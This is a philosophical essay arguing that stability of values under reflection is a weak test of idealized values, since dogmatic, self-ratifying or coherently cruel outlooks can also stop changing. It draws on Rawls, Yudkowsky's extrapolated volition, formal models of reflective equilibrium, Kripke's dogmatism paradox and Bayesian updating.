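# Dogmatic and self-sealing beliefs as false endpoints of reflection on values

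## Stability under reflection as a test of a person's values

Idealized values are the values a person would hold after some specified improvement, such as learning more facts or reasoning for longer. Several philosophers and some artificial intelligence researchers have proposed that these are the person's real values and have more authority than what the person wants now. The usual way to reach them is reflection, which means examining one's values in the light of facts, arguments, experiences and other people's views, and possibly changing them. Reflection can go on indefinitely, so anyone who proposes this needs a way to tell when it has finished. The obvious sign is that the person's values have stopped changing.

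Stability can be a misleading sign that a person has thought their values through. A fanatic's values have also stopped changing, as have those of a believer who has an answer ready for every piece of counterevidence. Their stability is hard to distinguish from the kind that comes from careful thought, because a thoughtful person with firm convictions may behave much like a fanatic on any given day.

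### From present wants to idealized values

Suppose a man adores his puppy and spends his weekends making it happy, but the puppy is really a simple robot with no experiences. If he found out, he would stop caring about its happiness. He wants an animal to enjoy itself, so it seems wrong to say that he values taking this machine to the park. He is wasting his weekends because he doesn't know the puppy is a robot.

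In other cases, learning a fact is not enough to correct a person's preferences. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. If she has a ticket to Los Angeles, she will pay a small fee to swap it for San Francisco, another to swap that for New York, and a third to swap that for Los Angeles. She then has the ticket she started with and has paid three fees. If she saw this, she would probably drop one of the three preferences. But facts about the cities don't determine which one she should drop, so she has to decide by appeal to other things she cares about. Different ways of deciding may leave her with different preferences.

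Idealizing subjectivism is a general theory of value that fits such cases. On this view, a thing is valuable in itself, relative to a given person, if and only if that person would have certain attitudes towards it, such as desire or endorsement, after going through an idealization procedure, and it is valuable *because* the person would have them. Someone who thinks that value exists independently of anybody's attitudes could agree that fully informed people would desire what is valuable, but would deny that their desire makes it valuable. For the idealizing subjectivist, the idealized attitudes do make the thing valuable, so nobody can catch a faulty procedure by comparing its output with an independent truth about value.

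### Reflective equilibrium and extrapolated volition

The best-known procedure for this kind of reflection in moral philosophy is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), drawing on Nelson Goodman's account of how people justify rules of logic. A person starts from considered judgments, meaning those she makes calmly, with decent information and nothing to gain, and looks for general principles that would account for them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she may revise either. She reaches equilibrium when her judgments, principles and background theories fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls treated even his firm starting convictions, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, as "provisional fixed points" that further reflection might change. Rawls used this process to look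 for principles of justice. Some idealizing subjectivists go further and hold that the equilibrium determines what is valuable for the person.

An equilibrium may be narrow or wide. The earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* gives an example of the narrow kind. Many people start out thinking that rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. Then they notice that everybody ages, while people do not change race, so a rule that treats the old differently from the young, applied over whole lifetimes, need not leave one person worse off than another. Some of them conclude that age rationing might be acceptable under certain conditions. Their equilibrium is narrow because they have only compared cases with a principle or two. To reach a wide equilibrium, they would also have to consider rival moral theories, the arguments for and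 against each, and relevant findings from psychology, economics and other fields. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider all of these, so in practice a wide equilibrium means one reached after considering at least the leading alternatives.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) considered what a machine far more powerful than its makers should be built to do. He proposed that it act on what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, wherever those extended wishes agree. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates Steve,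 believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified at his plan if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, lists three ways to extend a person's volition: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-knowledge, with some added self-control. On this account, the machine should not decide for people where their extended volitions still disagree. For example, it should keep people from being turned into paperclips, which nearly everyone might want to avoid, but it should not choose their pizza toppings.

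### When reflection may stop

Anyone who defines a person's values as the result of a process has to say which result counts, because the process may give different answers at different times. A fixed budget of thought is hard to justify. If your values are whatever ten copies of you would settle on after a thousand years of discussion, there is no clear reason to choose those numbers over a hundred copies or a million years. Whatever the budget, a little more thought might have exposed a mistake that is now part of the definition of what is good for you. One also can't set the budget by working out how much thought it takes to reach the right answer, because on this view the only right answer is the one the process gives.

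"No further change" seems like a good stopping point for reflection. It requires no arbitrary number, because once values have permanently settled, any longer reflection returns the same ones. It also fits the reason for idealizing. The problem with the puppy owner's present wants was that he would abandon them if he knew more, which cannot be true of permanently settled values.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared the end of reflection on one's desires with the end of checking a sum, a comparison that Holton (2009) examines in *Identification*. On Frankfurt's account, someone who has added up a column several times and decides that no more checking is warranted expects that accurate reviews would always confirm her answer. Holton doubts that she needs this expectation, since a person can stand by a belief while suspecting that she may one day reopen it. He also doubts that the comparison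 fits a conflict between desires, where a person seems simply to embrace one desire and outlaw the other. The comparison is also difficult to apply to values because an idealizing subjectivist has nothing comparable to the rules of arithmetic to determine which reviews are accurate. A person can expect endless confirmation of her values merely because she intends to review them in the same way every time.

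"Stopped changing" is also ambiguous, as is "reflective equilibrium", which writers use for two different states. Rawls meant a temporary one. *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* (Mikhail 2011) reprints the passage where Rawls describes judgments and principles as finally in order, then immediately adds that "this equilibrium is not necessarily stable", since an awkward case or another look at the assumptions may upset it. In discussions of AI, the phrase often means the state a person would be in after considering every argument there is, so that no further argument could disturb it.

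Nobody has shown that any actual person has a final state of this second kind. Someone's views might drift among several positions forever, or settle on different ones depending on which argument came first. Rawls accepted that even one person might have no unique equilibrium. Yudkowsky acknowledged that, in his own proposal, different starting definitions of volition might lead to different end states, each consistent by its own standards. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, simulated a formal model of the method and found that it increased agreement without yielding a unique result.

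An idealizing subjectivist who relies on stability needs values that no further reflection would change. Temporary stability is too easy to achieve, since a person's values can be stable just from one conversation to the next. But temporary stability is all anyone ever observes, so people who call their values final are predicting how they would respond to arguments they have not heard.

### Fixed points

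Let v stand for a person's values and e for an input to reflection (a fact, an argument or an experience). Let R(v, e) be the values the person holds after dealing with e. Then v is a fixed point of reflection if R(v, e) = v for every e the person encounters.

A fixed point of reflection is always relative to some set of inputs, E. It is a temporary equilibrium if E contains only what has come up so far, and the final state if E contains every fact, argument and experience that could bear on the matter. Moving from a narrow equilibrium to a wide one enlarges E, so values that were stable before may change.

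Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, wrote down a version of the process that a computer can run. Their agent has commitments, which are sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles. She picks the theory that scores best given her commitments, then the commitments that score best given the theory, and repeats. The score is a weighted sum:

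Z = α_A · account + α_S · systematicity + α_F · faithfulness

Account measures how well the theory agrees with the commitments. Systematicity is higher when few principles have many implications, and faithfulness is higher when the agent has kept more of her initial commitments. The score is a weighted average of the three, and a weight can be zero. The agent stops at a fixed point, where neither step changes anything. Beisbart and his co-authors prove that she always reaches one, because there are finitely many combinations of commitments and theory and no step lowers the score.

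Where she stops may still be a poor place. What they call a full reflective equilibrium must have the highest score of any combination, and its theory must entail all the commitments and nothing else. But each step adjusts one half of the combination while holding the other still, so the agent can get stuck at a pair that neither step improves, even though some quite different pair would score higher. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, a numerical study of the original model and three variants, found that full equilibria made up a rather low share of the fixed points in all of them. This agent is not dodging anything, either. Every relevant sentence is available to her from the start, and she still often halts short of the goal. (The fixed stock of sentences is itself a limit. A fixed point in the model carries no guarantee about an argument from outside the stock.)

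The same formula describes a stubborn agent, who gives no weight to account and some weight to faithfulness. When she revises her commitments, only faithfulness affects the score, so she keeps all her initial commitments, whatever her theory implies. She reaches a fixed point as reliably as the first agent did.

### Completed and blocked reflection

Two brothers think it would be wrong to move their mother into a nursing home. A cousin who works as a nurse writes to each of them, arguing that their mother would be safer there. The elder reads the letter, visits the home, talks to his mother, and concludes that the danger is mostly at night and that a paid carer could deal with it. The younger sees who the letter is from and puts it in a drawer unopened.

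Neither brother changes his mind. If v is the conviction they share and e is the letter, then R(v, e) = v for both, and a record of what each believed before and after would be the same. The brothers differ in how they would have responded to another letter. Suppose the cousin had instead sent a letter, e′, saying that their mother had twice wandered onto a main road in the dark and that no carer was available. The elder brother would probably have given way, so for him R(v, e′) is not v. For the younger, R(v, e′) is still v, because he would have put that letter in the drawer too.

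The elder brother's reflection is completed, at least as regards the inputs he has met: his values stayed put because he weighed what told against them and found it insufficient. The younger brother's is blocked, and his conviction is a spurious fixed point, meaning a set of values that stays unchanged because the process ignores, discredits or avoids whatever could change it. He need not have left the letter sealed to get this result. He could have read every word and decided that his cousin only writes such things because nursing homes pay her. (If they do pay her, some suspicion is reasonable, which is one reason why blocked reflection can be hard to spot.)

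Enlarging E helps with a person who merely avoids inputs. We could require the younger brother to open his post, or define idealized values as those that survive every argument. But a larger E makes no difference if R returns v whatever the input. In the limiting case, where R(v, e) = v for every v and every e, any values, however cruel or kind, are a fixed point over the largest E anyone could specify.

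Yudkowsky briefly considers a similar case. His Fred might refuse to consider that the diamond is in box B, or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and yet be indignant and bewildered on finding box A empty. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition "muddled", which seems right. The muddle shows because Fred will open the box and be upset. If he also had an explanation for the empty box, his attitudes would no longer conflict in this way. With values, at least as idealizing subjectivists understand them, there may be nothing comparable to check against.

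So R(v, e) = v is not enough on its own. Requiring the idealized person to approve of the process adds little, since a procedure can be self-ratifying, producing people who approve of it whatever it has done to them. The example of the brothers suggests an openness condition, under which values count as stable only if they could have changed in response to good reasons. It is hard to state this condition so that the younger brother fails it and reasonable people pass. The elder brother may well leave his cousin's tenth letter unopened if the first nine all made the same argument. And few people would call someone closed-minded for refusing to try an addictive drug, knowing that after a month on it she would rank the drug above everything else in her life, even though she is avoiding an experience that would change her values.

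## Why self-endorsement and coherence are weak tests

A fanatic can approve of the way she came by her values and have values that fit together. Self-endorsement and coherence are reasonable things to want from reflection, but we can't rely on these simpler checks to catch people like the younger brother, so we still need an openness condition.

### Approving of how one's values came about

Suppose a treatment makes people want as many paperclips as possible to exist and care about nothing else. When asked afterwards whether the treatment was good, a patient says it was the best thing that ever happened to her. She says she used to waste her time on friends and music, and now she knows what matters.

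Her answer is easy to predict, for reasons that have little to do with paperclips:

1. A procedure leaves a person with values Y.
2. She now judges everything by Y, including procedures for forming values.
3. By the standard of Y, this procedure did well. It produced somebody who pursues Y, and if its results define what is valuable for her, it also implies that Y is the right thing to pursue.
4. So she approves of the procedure.

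These steps don't depend on what Y is or on how the procedure works. They apply to ten years of patient study and to a blow on the head that leaves someone with a new passion. So a huge variety of procedures, including brainwashing, are self-ratifying.

The third step can fail. Someone whose captors tortured him into pacifism may condemn what they did to him. The test therefore has some value, since a person who is appalled by a procedure after going through it has some reason to distrust its effect on her. But a competent brainwasher could also make his victim believe that the torture was a special case, a painful but necessary awakening, which is probably easier than making him a pacifist in the first place.

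Self-ratification also gives no way to choose between procedures that lead to opposite results. Suppose a novel with no falsehoods or bad logic turns most altruists who read it into egoists. If an altruist's idealized self has read it, that self is an egoist who is grateful for the book, and if not, that self is an altruist who is glad to have avoided it. Each would approve of her own route, so the altruist can't use their approval to choose between them. Similarly, a club in which the oldest member decides everything will probably keep that rule if the oldest member reviews it, and a club that votes may well vote to go on voting.

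The younger brother easily passes this test. He thinks his cousin's letters belong in a drawer, and because he never reads them, he will probably keep thinking so.

### Who chooses the procedure

The patient's approval is suspect because the treatment produced it. It seems better to ask her before the treatment, and to use a person's present attitudes to decide how to idealize her. Yudkowsky's phrase about being "more the people we wished we were" suggests this approach, since the wishes are ones that people already have.

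A person's present attitudes may not be enough to settle how they should reflect on their values. Few people have a settled plan for improving their values, and what they would choose may depend on which books they read last. If someone is torn between two procedures, saying that the better one should decide doesn't help. It is also unclear why attitudes about procedures should overrule all the others. Suppose a woman wants a colleague to fail and suffer, and wishes she didn't want this. Most of us would like her wish to prevail, but it is also a desire, and being about another desire doesn't obviously give it more authority. Or suppose a believer has doubts about his church and wishes he were free of them. A procedure that follows his wishes would remove his doubts, which are the one thing that might have changed his mind.

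Letting present attitudes choose would also put them beyond criticism, but people do question their own methods. Someone who favours a certain way of balancing principles against judgments about cases may decide that the method is at fault if she learns that it would make her give up something she cherishes.

Some people would choose to fix certain values and beliefs before learning much, and to protect them from whatever came later. Such a person would reach a stable equilibrium but remain permanently ignorant. Judged by his present attitudes, this outcome would not be a mistake, because it came from the procedure he preferred.

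The definition becomes circular if we reject that procedure on the grounds that he wouldn't choose it if he were better informed or more thoughtful, because this replaces his present attitudes with his idealized ones. His real values are then those he would have after the right idealization, and the right idealization is the one he would choose if he were idealized. We still have to say how he should be idealized. If the answer is "in the right way", we have learned nothing. If it is "in any way that the resulting person would choose", self-ratification is again the only test, and the paperclip treatment passes it.

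One could instead pick a procedure without consulting the person. The most plausible one is to give him full information, which would by definition end the ignorant equilibrium, though whether anyone may impose it on a person who rejects it is a further question. But full information doesn't determine how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition, or whether the wish should override the desire in the case of the woman with the colleague.

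Most sensible ways of idealizing a person may produce roughly the same values, so an idealizing subjectivist may hope that the choice among them doesn't matter much. It is hard to think of one that would leave an ordinary person wanting to eat as many bricks as she can, and she can be confident that this would be a mistake for her without first choosing an official procedure. But if brainwashing also counts as a procedure, some idealized selves will want bricks, paperclips or anything else. The subjectivist has to exclude brainwashing before the procedures agree, so their agreement can't be her reason for excluding it.

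### The coherent killer

Coherence seems a more demanding test than self-endorsement, because a person can feel strongly that their reflection went well even when their judgments and principles don't support one another.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010) that reflective equilibrium isn't a demanding enough test. They imagine someone whose considered judgments favour killing people at random. Edward (2022), in *Against evil reflective equilibrium*, varies the case slightly. A man in a crowd judges that morality requires him to kill a few of the people around him, and he judges the same in a second and a third crowd. He then formulates the principle that in any crowded situation one must kill a few random people, and finds that it accounts for all his judgments, so his principle and judgments are fully coherent.

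*Moral Inquiry and Mob Psychology* (Lenman 2015) reconstructs the general point that the results of reflective equilibrium depend on the judgments it starts from. If so, reaching equilibrium makes a set of views more credible only when there is separate reason to trust those starting judgments. Anyone who had another way to tell which moral judgments to trust might not need the method.

Philosophers had been making related complaints since the 1970s. R. M. Hare objected that the judgments being balanced might be products of prejudice. Peter Singer suspected that many of them came from discarded religions and old customs. Richard Brandt doubted that believing something firmly gives it any credibility, and asked, in a passage quoted by Knight in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (2006), "Is one coherent set of fictions supposed to be better than another?" Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett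 gave the example of people who think that black is due after a run of reds at roulette. If these people adopt a principle to that effect, it will fit their judgments but still be false.

Brandt also thought the method too conservative, a mere "re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". His objection is that people revise too little, because the method requires them to give up a belief only when it clashes with another. A person with consistent prejudices would never have to change. The killer example is different because it shows that someone can reach equilibrium with terrible views however much he revises. The conservatism objection is closer to the worry about dogmatism, and there are better answers to it.

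### Filters and wider reflection

Rawls's restriction to considered judgments excludes judgments that people make hesitantly or when they are upset, frightened or likely to gain. This would remove much ordinary bias, but it wouldn't obviously remove the killer's judgments, since he may be calm, certain and indifferent to his own advantage.

Edward thinks they can do more than this. Anyone who uses the method presumably believes that people ought to use it, and people can't use it while they are upset or frightened. A principle that requires killings in every crowd would keep people frightened much of the time, so the killer's principle conflicts with that belief. This argument is ingenious, but it seems to rule out only principles that cause widespread alarm. A principle that called for one secret killing a year would leave nearly everyone calm enough to reflect. Edward raises a similar doubt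 in a footnote, where he asks whether evil principles for very peculiar situations might still pass the test. The killer could also stop assuming that other people ought to use the method.

Filtering out judgments held without confidence may even make things worse. Knight rejects this filter with an example about two principles, P and Q, which give conflicting verdicts on ten cases. Someone accepts all ten of P's verdicts, but without much confidence. She is completely confident of one of Q's verdicts and has no confidence in the other nine. If only confident judgments count, one judgment supports Q and none supports P, although P fits what she thinks in nine cases out of ten. Knight would weigh all ten tentative judgments against the firm one. The example matters for dogmatic beliefs because fanatics have many confident judgments, and the filter discards the doubts that might have changed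 their minds.

Knight relies more on wide equilibrium and widens it further. In his version, a person may combine parts of rival moral theories. She looks at what other people believe, inside and outside her society, and tries to explain the differences. She also seeks out experiences that could offset the biases of her upbringing. For instance, a white middle-class man might watch a film about the lives of black working-class women. Here Knight follows Michael DePaul, who distinguished this "radical" reflection from a conservative kind in which the person only repairs inconsistencies among her starting views, which a machine could perhaps do for her.

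This is a good answer to the conservatism charge. A man who has to ask where his views on sex came from may well drop them if he inherited them from a religion he no longer believes in, even if they were consistent. Knight admits that a person may keep a prejudice by finding a plausible-looking rationale for it. He replies that where prejudice survives the fullest reflection, there is very little anyone can do to remove it, and that other methods of moral justification do no better.

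The reply is a fair defence of reflective equilibrium against its rivals, but it helps less with detecting spurious fixed points. Knight's requirements add inputs that a person must consider, which makes no difference to someone who gives those inputs no weight. If considering an input means being disposed to learn from it, then the requirements already assume a condition of openness, and we still need to know what that condition is.

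### Being justified and being right

Beisbart and Brun (2024) give the fullest recent defence of reflective equilibrium in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* They think critics who cite bad starting points often expect too much of the method. On their account, reflective equilibrium concerns whether a person is justified in holding a view, given her position. People can be justified in believing falsehoods, and no account of justification can turn arbitrary input into sensible output. Some starting points may also be so bad that the person never reaches equilibrium, in which case she has no justification.

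They do accept that a decent method should help people find and correct their mistakes, and they describe several ways it can, including through background theories. The gambler who expects black may also accept probability theory, which gives him a reason to stop. Other background theories concern sources of judgment, such as memory, testimony or intuition, and when to trust them. A person might conclude from such a theory that all her particular moral convictions come from her upbringing, and discount them.

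Beisbart and Brun point out that if consistency were the only requirement, she could reach equilibrium trivially by declaring any consistent set of her commitments to be her theory. So they also require virtues such as simplicity and broad scope, which may give her a reason to revise commitments that never contradicted one another. If nothing limited her revisions, she could pick any theory and adopt whatever it implied, so they also require her to respect her starting commitments, but only enough to avoid changing the subject. For example, someone who denies that promises have any force hardly has a theory of promises. This requirement still allows drastic revision, which makes the conservatism charge hard to sustain against their version.

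The killer is harder to rule out. His principle is simple and covers every crowd, so he does well on theoretical virtues. Beisbart and Brun can reply that coherence only amplifies credibility that is already there. In the final state, some commitments must have credibility independent of how well they fit with the rest, and perhaps none of his do. Beisbart and Brun argue that most people's starting points are good enough because a normal person's sense of what is credible tracks real credibility reasonably well, which is presumably not true of the killer.

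An idealizing subjectivist can't simply use this defence. Beisbart and Brun can say that the killer is justified, or seems to be, but is still wrong. On the subjectivist's view, equilibrium *determines* what is valuable for a person, so there is no further fact for the killer to be wrong about. If he has reached the right kind of equilibrium, killing people in crowds is valuable relative to him. The requirement of independent credibility is also harder to interpret. The credibility of a memory of where one left the keys has to do with where the keys are. For a basic value, the subjectivist has to explain what makes it credible other than the person's attitudes, or else which of those attitudes count and why.

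Lenman, who also rejects an independent moral reality, answers Kelly and McGrath in another way. He treats moral inquiry as a practical project in which people look for standards they can live by together, so it resembles reaching a political agreement more than doing science. He quotes Bernard Williams to the effect that the starting intuitions need to be ours but don't need to be correct in some ultimate sense. On this view the method is somewhat conservative, but harmlessly so, because people have to start somewhere.

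This raises the worry in Lenman's title that, without independent truths to discover, moral inquiry is only mob psychology. He replies that we can still tell good ways of forming moral beliefs from bad ones. He imagines Ian, a 13-year-old who bullies a boy called Mark and mainly notices how funny Mark's reactions are. Two years later, Ian pays attention to how Mark felt and is ashamed. Ian's beliefs have improved because he now attends to the right things. Trial by combat is a stupid way to settle a moral dispute because the result doesn't depend on any of the things we should attend to.

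Lenman acknowledges that this is itself a moral judgment. He thinks that saying what a good inquirer attends to is mostly a part of ethics. He also denies that coherence is a master value. If it were, people might sensibly choose to become everything they now loathe, provided the result was coherent. So he can condemn the killer for ignoring what killing does to his victims, but he does so by standards the killer doesn't share. Lenman has given up on finding a neutral test that the killer would fail.

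### Caligula and the decent dogmatist

Allan Gibbard illustrated the difficulty with an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. This Caligula makes no mistakes of fact or logic, and his aims don't conflict. Gibbard was replying to Christine Korsgaard, who argues that anyone who values anything is thereby committed to valuing humanity. If she is right, a fully coherent Caligula is impossible, because his own values would require him to stop. Otherwise, he could know all the facts, be fully consistent, and still want to make others suffer.

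Sharon Street thinks an ideally coherent Caligula is possible and accepts that he would have reason to torture people. On her view, what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from her own judgments about reasons, once they are coherent. In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) she defends the possibility of such "ideally coherent eccentrics", and argues that they seem absurd partly because we imagine them carelessly. The title refers to Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future in the usual way, except that he doesn't mind what will happen to him on any future Tuesday. He would schedule an agonizing operation for a Tuesday to avoid a slight pain on a Wednesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, reports one way she fills in the story. If his preferences change at midnight, he will wake up on Tuesday horrified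 by what he arranged. His earlier and later selves then work against each other, so he is hardly a model of coherence. If he is still indifferent when Tuesday comes, the conflict disappears, but he is much stranger than he first seemed, because he doesn't mind his agony even while it is happening.

Street also separates moral reasons from reasons overall. People who hear that Caligula has reason to torture may recoil because they take this to mean that torture is morally acceptable for him. She can agree that it is morally wrong and still hold that, all things considered, he has reason to do it. Some will find this nearly as bad, because they want to say that Caligula is mistaken even about what he has reason to do, all things considered.

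She counters that if value were independent of anyone's attitudes, we would have little assurance of having found it. A great many coherent outlooks are possible, and ours might be one of the wrong ones, just as a lottery ticket might be a losing one. One objection is that we know every ticket in a fair lottery has the same chance of winning, but we have no reason to give every outlook the same chance of being true. For example, we may think it far more likely that suffering is bad than that it is good. That seems reasonable, though Caligula could defend his own outlook in the same way.

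Caligula's defect need not be a failure to reflect. Suppose he once spared his sister from torture, and then somebody asked him why her suffering was any less valuable than a stranger's. He thought about it for a week, found no good answer, and stopped sparing her, so he became even worse by listening to an argument and changing his mind.

Now take a man who believes that slavery is wrong. His parents taught him this, and also taught him that anyone who questions what they said is a liar. He has never thought about the matter since. Had they taught him that slavery was right, he would be defending it now, with the same confidence and the same reply to critics. His conviction is a good one and he would be a much better neighbour than Caligula, but it is a spurious fixed point. (Plenty of people refuse to debate slavery because they have already thought about it, which is another matter.)

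An openness condition should exclude the man with the sealed conviction, but there is no reason to expect it to exclude Caligula. A rule against cruel values would exclude Caligula but not the other man. An idealizing subjectivist who wanted such a rule would also have to explain where it came from, if not from Caligula's own idealized attitudes. A moral realist has an easier time, because she can say that Caligula reflected well but missed the truth.

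Terrible values are often a sign that someone's reflection has gone wrong. Slave owners told themselves falsehoods about the people they owned, and had a strong interest in not looking closely. So it is sensible to be suspicious when somebody defends cruelty and claims to have thought it through. But this is a generalization about human beings, not a definition of blocked reflection. If we used it as one, we would count every open-minded person with bad values as a dogmatist and miss every dogmatist with good values.

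Kelly and McGrath's killer could be of either kind. If he dismisses every objector as a coward without weighing what they say, he has the younger brother's problem as well as a horrible principle. But perhaps he has heard them out, would have changed his mind if they had exposed a conflict in his values, and still thinks he ought to kill. Anyone who thinks he is mistaken must then object to his values rather than to how he reflected.

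## Dogmatism as a way of handling evidence

Dogmatism means holding a belief or value under a policy of giving no weight to considerations against it. Any belief can be dogmatic, even one that is true or weakly held. The younger brother may be right about the nursing home, and he may be no surer of his view than the elder brother is. He is still a dogmatist because of how he treats his cousin's letters.

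*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) gives an example of a weak belief held dogmatically. Bill has to jump from the thirteenth floor of a burning building to save his life. He half believes that he has the nerve, and he thinks he will only manage it if he goes on believing this. So he avoids estimating the height of the building or thinking about his fear of heights. This is dogmatic, but it is also quite sensible, since accuracy is not his main concern. By contrast, a woman who is almost certain that she locked her front door is not being dogmatic if she goes home when a neighbour rings to say it is open.

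On the same paper's account, dogmatism is a deliberate resolution, and only people who have made one are to blame. But when we judge whether values are stable, a dogmatic habit is as much of a problem as a resolution. The younger brother may never have decided anything about his cousin's letters, but what matters is how he would respond to a good argument. For the same reason, someone who has never met counterevidence but would have listened to it is not a dogmatist.

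### Kripke's paradox

In a 1972 lecture at Cambridge, the philosopher Saul Kripke presented an argument that people should be dogmatic about everything they know. Harman (1973) published a version of it in *Thought, Selections*. Suppose you know that your car is in the car park where you left it this morning.

1. Since the car is there, any evidence that it isn't there is misleading, meaning that it points to a false conclusion.
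2. You can work this out, so you know that any such evidence is misleading.
3. You want to keep your true belief about the car and avoid a false one, and nothing else is at stake.
4. If such evidence influenced you, it could only cost you the true belief.
5. So you should resolve now to ignore any evidence that the car isn't there.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes a case in which you think that knowing where your car is parked permits you to ignore evidence that it isn't there. Doug, a reliable colleague, says he saw a car just like yours on the back of a tow truck. You dismiss his report as misleading, then a phone call from the towing company, and finally the sight of the empty parking space. Nobody should reason like this, but it is hard to find the faulty step. *Knowledge And Dogmatism* (2013) explains how a sceptic can use the puzzle to argue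 that nobody knows anything: if knowledge would permit people to ignore evidence, and nothing permits that, then there is no knowledge.

Harman replies that new evidence can destroy the knowledge the resolution rested on. Suppose your friend Donald told you he was spending the summer in Italy, and you saw him off at the airport. He is in Italy, and you know it. Then you read two letters from him, postmarked San Francisco, saying that he has moved there for the summer. Donald arranged the letters as a trick, but once you have read them, you are no longer justified in thinking that he is in Italy. You therefore no longer know that he is there, so you no longer know that the letters are misleading and can't ignore them on that basis.

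Roy Sorensen developed this reply. You do know that if your car is in the car park, then a report that someone towed it is misleading. Normally, if you know that one thing implies another, you can learn the first and infer the second. Here, learning that Doug has reported the car towed gives you a reason to doubt that it is there, so you can't go on to infer that he is wrong. Sorensen calls this useless knowledge, because it disappears when you try to apply it. He contrasts it with the case of an auditor who expects a company to give her a biased list of facts. She may ignore the list when it arrives, because she has separate evidence about the people who compiled it. The younger brother would be in her position if he had found out that nursing homes pay his cousin, but not if his only objection to the letters is that they disagree with him.

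Simpson (2024), in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, rejects the second step instead. Elena knows that she has an exam tomorrow because her teacher said so. She also realizes that if her trustworthy friend Bobbie told her it was cancelled, she couldn't reasonably dismiss his word, or anyone else's, as misleading just because of what she knows now. Simpson concludes that she can know about the exam without being in a position to know that all evidence against it is misleading. This would stop the argument early. But if there is an exam, it follows trivially that any evidence against it points to a falsehood, and it is odd if Elena can know there is an exam and see that this follows, but can't know that the evidence points to a falsehood.

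### Precautions against losing a belief

Harman's reply applies to people who have already received the evidence. Kripke pointed out that he was concerned with a resolution made in advance, while the person still has the knowledge. *Fallibility and Dogmatism* (Salow 2024) gives examples of what someone might do at that stage, such as avoiding anyone who disagrees or taking a pill that prevents her from changing her mind. The younger brother's drawer is a precaution of this sort.

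Many such precautions are pointless given what the person already believes. Suppose you believe that Arsenal won last night because you read it in the *Times*. You would give up this belief if the *Guardian* reported a defeat, but you don't need to avoid the *Guardian* to protect the belief. It is a decent paper, so you presumably expect it to report a win too. If you thought it might well report a defeat, you would already have some doubt about the result.

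Salow allows that a person may sometimes be entitled to a belief while thinking that a certain book might contain strong evidence against it. She could reason that reading the book will either make no difference or make her lose a true belief, so she should not read it. Salow thinks this reasoning relies on the wrong rule. The person should avoid the book only if she believes that, if reading it makes a difference, the difference will be for the worse. But while supposing that the book contains strong evidence against her belief, she can't simply assume that the belief is true.

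A more common answer uses probabilities. Suppose you are 99% sure that a mushroom is edible, and you have a friend who objects to every poisonous mushroom and to one in a hundred edible ones. If you show her the mushroom, there is about a 2% chance that she will object, and about a 50% chance that any objection is mistaken. You should still ask her, because a correct objection may save your life, while a mistaken one only makes you miss a meal. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, a person never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before she decides. Real evidence takes time and attention, so his result doesn't imply a duty to read everything.

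Carter and Hawthorne take up the paradox in *Dogmatism & Inquiry*, starting from the view that inquiry aims at knowledge. If misleading evidence can destroy knowledge, then someone who already knows the answer to a question seems, at least in some cases, to have a duty to avoid further evidence about it. Carter and Hawthorne think this is a substantive challenge, and look for a way to hold that inquiry aims at knowledge without accepting such a duty.

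A few philosophers accept a limited dogmatism. Fantl defends a "forward-looking" version in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, and *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* argues that ignoring evidence against what one knows is not necessarily wrong if all one cares about is keeping the true belief. If an airport guard knows that a passenger is carrying nothing dangerous, she has no need to search him. This seems right, but a guard who merely thinks she knows will be just as confident in letting him through without a search. The paper accepts that dogmatism is a poor general strategy, because many of our beliefs are false. The permission to ignore evidence therefore does little to distinguish completed reflection from blocked reflection, since everyone who has sealed off a belief will think the permission applies to them.

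### Certainty and updating

Probabilities also make it possible to say exactly how high confidence differs from a closed mind. The standard rule for changing one's confidence in a claim can be written with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. When evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the claim is false, the ratio is 1/1,000.

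Suppose a woman thinks the odds are a million to one that a coin is fair rather than two-headed. She tosses it ten times and gets ten heads. A two-headed coin would always do this, and a fair one would do it once in 1,024 attempts, so the likelihood ratio is roughly 1,000 to one against fairness. Her odds fall to about a thousand to one. She tosses it ten more times and gets ten more heads, which is independent evidence of the same strength, and her odds fall to about one to one. Twenty tosses have taken her from near certainty that the coin is fair to thinking the two possibilities about equally likely.

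Now suppose that she had given the fair coin a probability of exactly 1. The probability that it is two-headed is then 0, and the rule multiplies that 0 by the strength of the evidence:

P(fair | heads) = P(heads | fair) × 1 / [P(heads | fair) × 1 + P(heads | two-headed) × 0] = 1

The woman who starts out certain still assigns a probability of 1 after ten heads, and after ten thousand. Ordinary updating never lowers a probability of 1, though some versions of probability theory let a person lose a certainty when she meets something to which she gave no chance at all. The woman who starts with odds of a million to one is nearly certain, but twenty heads are enough to make her doubt.

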